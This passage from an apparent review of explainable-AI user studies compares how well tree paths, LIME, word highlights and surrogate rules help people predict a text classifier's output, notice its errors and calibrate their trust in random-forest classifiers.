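Only the second task tests whether people can predict the network's output, because a guess counted as correct if it matched the network's class, even when the network was wrong. The trees did well on this task, and on the reviews the difference from LIME was not statistically significant. But the task is easier than Hase and Bansal's, because someone who sees the phrase "a complete waste" can guess "negative" without learning how the network would treat another review.

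More recent simulation tests involve language models that explain their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design, with both people and language models making the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare a model's own reasons with feature scores put into words. The second paper is more relevant to forests, since a program could put a forest's contribution scores into words in the same way.

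### Reading small trees and tables

Prediction is much easier when people can see the whole model. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, showed 69 researchers and students single trees with 3 to 11 leaves. When participants classified a case by following the tree on the screen, 97.6% of their answers were correct. In the hardest of the four timed tasks, 72.8% were correct, with data-mining experts at 89% and students at 64%.

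How far down the tree people had to read slowed them more than any other factor. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased the time needed in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves had less effect on speed, but it correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with people's ratings of a tree's difficulty. Depth matters more than the number of leaves for a local explanation, because the reader follows one path and can ignore the rest of the tree. The deepest questions went down only seven levels, far fewer than a typical path in a large text forest.

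Participants also compared pairs of displays on a scale from −3 to 3. They preferred a drawn tree to plain text by 2.31 points and meaningful names to random ones by 1.54. The second preference counts against paths that test embedding dimensions, which have no meaningful names.

The form of the model also affects how well people can use it. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), people answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with decision tables than with binary trees or rules, and found tables easiest to use. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats, and each case matched exactly one row of the table. The matrix of the company's forest looks like a decision table, but each message matches three rows, one per tree. The reader has to average their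 values, and with 500 trees the advantage of a table would disappear.

### Noticing wrong predictions

Löfström and colleagues trained a random forest on 178 Swedish news articles, half about politics and half about social issues. The features recorded which words each article contained. The forest was right 74% of the time. The researchers explained each prediction with the deletion test, listing the words whose removal changed the class probabilities most.

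Six experts, three media researchers and three employees of a media company, each judged six articles. The forest had classified two correctly and two incorrectly, all four with high probability, and was unsure about the last two. The experts saw the text, the highlighted words and the probabilities for every article. For the first four, they also saw the predicted class. The three researchers knew the material well, and one of them had supplied it from his own project.

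For the two misclassified articles, the experts called the prediction correct in seven of 12 judgements and partly correct in one more. Some accepted the result even though they found the highlighted words odd. Löfström and colleagues warn that explanations may persuade people that a wrong prediction is right. Their experiment can't show that this happened, because no group judged the articles without explanations. Many of the articles were also hard to classify, and the experts sometimes disagreed with one another.

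The published summary counts seven of the experts' own labels for these two articles as correct. But several of their written comments make sense only if the table has swapped the two articles' labels. In that case, only five were correct. One expert, for example, agrees with the prediction because the article is clearly political, but the table lists the prediction as social issues.

In a separate survey, 24 non-experts assigned each of the forest's 28 most influential words to one of the two classes. The majority choice matched the forest's classification for 22 words. The exceptions included "Japan" and "light", which the forest associated with politics. These associations were probably accidental, because there were so few training articles.

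The forest's probability was a better sign of a possible error than the words were. The forest was right on 53% of the articles with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which made up 36% of the total, and on 85% of the rest. Showing people the probability and asking them to check the uncertain cases will therefore catch many errors. It would not have caught the two misclassified articles in the experiment, because Löfström and colleagues chose the errors with the highest probabilities.

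Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's first and third tasks also concern errors. In the first, no method reliably helped online workers choose the better classifier for product reviews. The trees may have done badly because participants preferred the explanation with more evidence, and the better network's trees tended to list fewer phrases.

In the third task, participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and phrases for and against the prediction, but not the document. On the reviews, the tree explanations scored 0.60 when the network was right and −0.40 when it was wrong, compared with 0.54 and −0.55 for random phrases. Most people seem to have accepted the predicted class in either case, so the gain from real explanations was small.

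### Trusting the model

*Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), a master's thesis, begins with an old finding from psychology that people complied with a request as readily when the reason given was empty as when it was informative. If explanations of a classifier work the same way, people could trust a false one as much as a true one. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports the experiment that tested this.

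The 327 participants (286 gave valid answers) each labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with a classifier's labels shown. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and the worst had been trained on reversed labels. Some participants also saw the four words that had most influenced the classifier, others saw four random words, and the rest saw no explanation. When a tweet was cut to its four influential words, the classifiers gave it the same label as the full text at least 97% of the time. With four random words, they did so 72% to 77% of the time, so even the random words contained some information.

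In this table, the first figure is the average trust that participants reported in a questionnaire. The second is the share of opportunities in which they changed a correct label to a wrong one to agree with the classifier.

| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 / 36% | 2.7 / 17% | 3.0 / 6% |
| 76% | 2.6 / 12% | 2.2 / 13% | 2.6 / 11% |
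| 3% | 1.9 / 7% | 2.0 / 7% | 2.0 / 9% |

A classifier's accuracy affected reported trust more than explanations did. No explanation raised reported trust in any classifier, and using random words as explanations lowered it for the medium-accuracy classifier. Participants could judge accuracy themselves because they had just labelled the same tweets. Explanations might have more influence in a specialised field, where readers can't easily tell whether a label is right.

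People's behaviour did not match their questionnaire answers. For the most accurate classifier, they reported the most trust when they saw no explanation, but they followed its mistakes most often (36% of the time) when they saw a truthful one. This classifier made about one mistake per set of 15 tweets, and each group had about 32 people, so the 36% represents at most 11 or 12 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

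People's sense of a model's predictability was also unreliable. Participants rated the worst classifier much less predictable than the best, although the two always gave opposite labels. Anyone who noticed this could have predicted both equally well.

Later work also suggests that accuracy matters. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues had people estimate prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI system. People trusted the system more when it was more accurate, while more human-like explanations generally made no difference. People can also trust the explanations themselves too much. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) showed five insurance fraud experts explanations of random forests trained on tabular data. The experts readily accepted them, even though three methods had ranked different features as most important.

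### Liking the explanation

People's ratings of explanations are the easiest outcome to collect, but they may be a poor guide to the other outcomes. Students in Hase and Bansal's study rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the students' accuracy at predicting the output. This range includes zero, so it wasn't clear from the ratings which explanations helped. A combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve predictions.

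For a comparison published in 2024, researchers recruited 42 people online to judge film reviews with and without four kinds of explanation. They counted an explanation as useful if it helped people classify a review faster. Rules were more useful than lists of important words, and Anchors was the most useful. But when participants chose the explanation they trusted most, 27 of 39 picked words from a logistic regression that described the classifier as a whole, and only one picked Anchors. The logistic regression also had the highest satisfaction rating, at 3.04 out of 5 against 2.62 for Anchors. Its words matched what people expected of a film review, which makes an explanation pleasant to read but doesn't show that it is right.

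Speed is also a doubtful measure of usefulness, because even a misleading hint can make people answer faster. The published results include response times but not whether the answers were correct.

The same researchers measured how often simple surrogate models matched the classifier's predictions. When both used 10,000 words, logistic regression matched on at least 99% of reviews and a decision tree with 20 rules matched on 76%. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gave logistic regression an obvious advantage because it is also linear. The result is therefore weak evidence that explanations based on word scores are generally more faithful than rules. The gap might have been much smaller if the researchers had explained their random forest instead.

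### Short explanations and exact ones

The best argument for simplifying an explanation is that people may then read it. Even in small trees, each extra level adds reading time, and a large forest has thousands of conditions per document. LIME only approximates the model, yet it had the highest scores in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's guessing task and gave the largest gain in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

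A surrogate can be useful without being very accurate. Someone who memorised the 20-rule tree could predict the classifier's label for about three reviews in four. The students in Hase and Bansal's study were right 63% of the time on film reviews before they saw explanations, although their test was harder because it included many of the model's mistakes.

The tree disagrees with the classifier on the remaining quarter of the reviews, but nothing in the tree marks these cases, so a reader would explain those predictions wrongly and with equal confidence. The details a surrogate omits may also be the ones that matter most. If a surrogate for the newsgroups forest left out "Posting" and "Host" and showed only words about religion, its explanations would look more sensible but hide the forest's reliance on message headers.

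But an exact explanation can also mislead people. Löfström and colleagues obtained their scores by running the forest itself, and experts still accepted wrong predictions. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, people copied the most accurate classifier's mistakes more often when they saw truthful highlights than random words, though there was no such difference for the other two classifiers. One likely reason is that a faithful explanation of an error shows the words that caused it, and people can find those words convincing.

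A short list of rules is probably enough to give a general idea of how the company's forest treats ordinary mail, provided the list states how often the rules agree with the forest. An employee deciding whether one customer's message has the wrong label needs more detail, such as the forest's probability, the trees that predicted a different label and the effect of deleting words. These are all exact, and they fit on one screen.

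None of these experiments compared a group shown the exact paths of a text forest with a group shown a simplified version. Hase and Bansal's design would suit such a test. Employees would predict the forest's labels for edited messages before and after seeing the explanations, and half of the original messages would be ones the forest had mislabeled. Employees would also mark the labels they believed to be wrong, because someone may learn to predict the forest's answers without getting better at noticing its errors.
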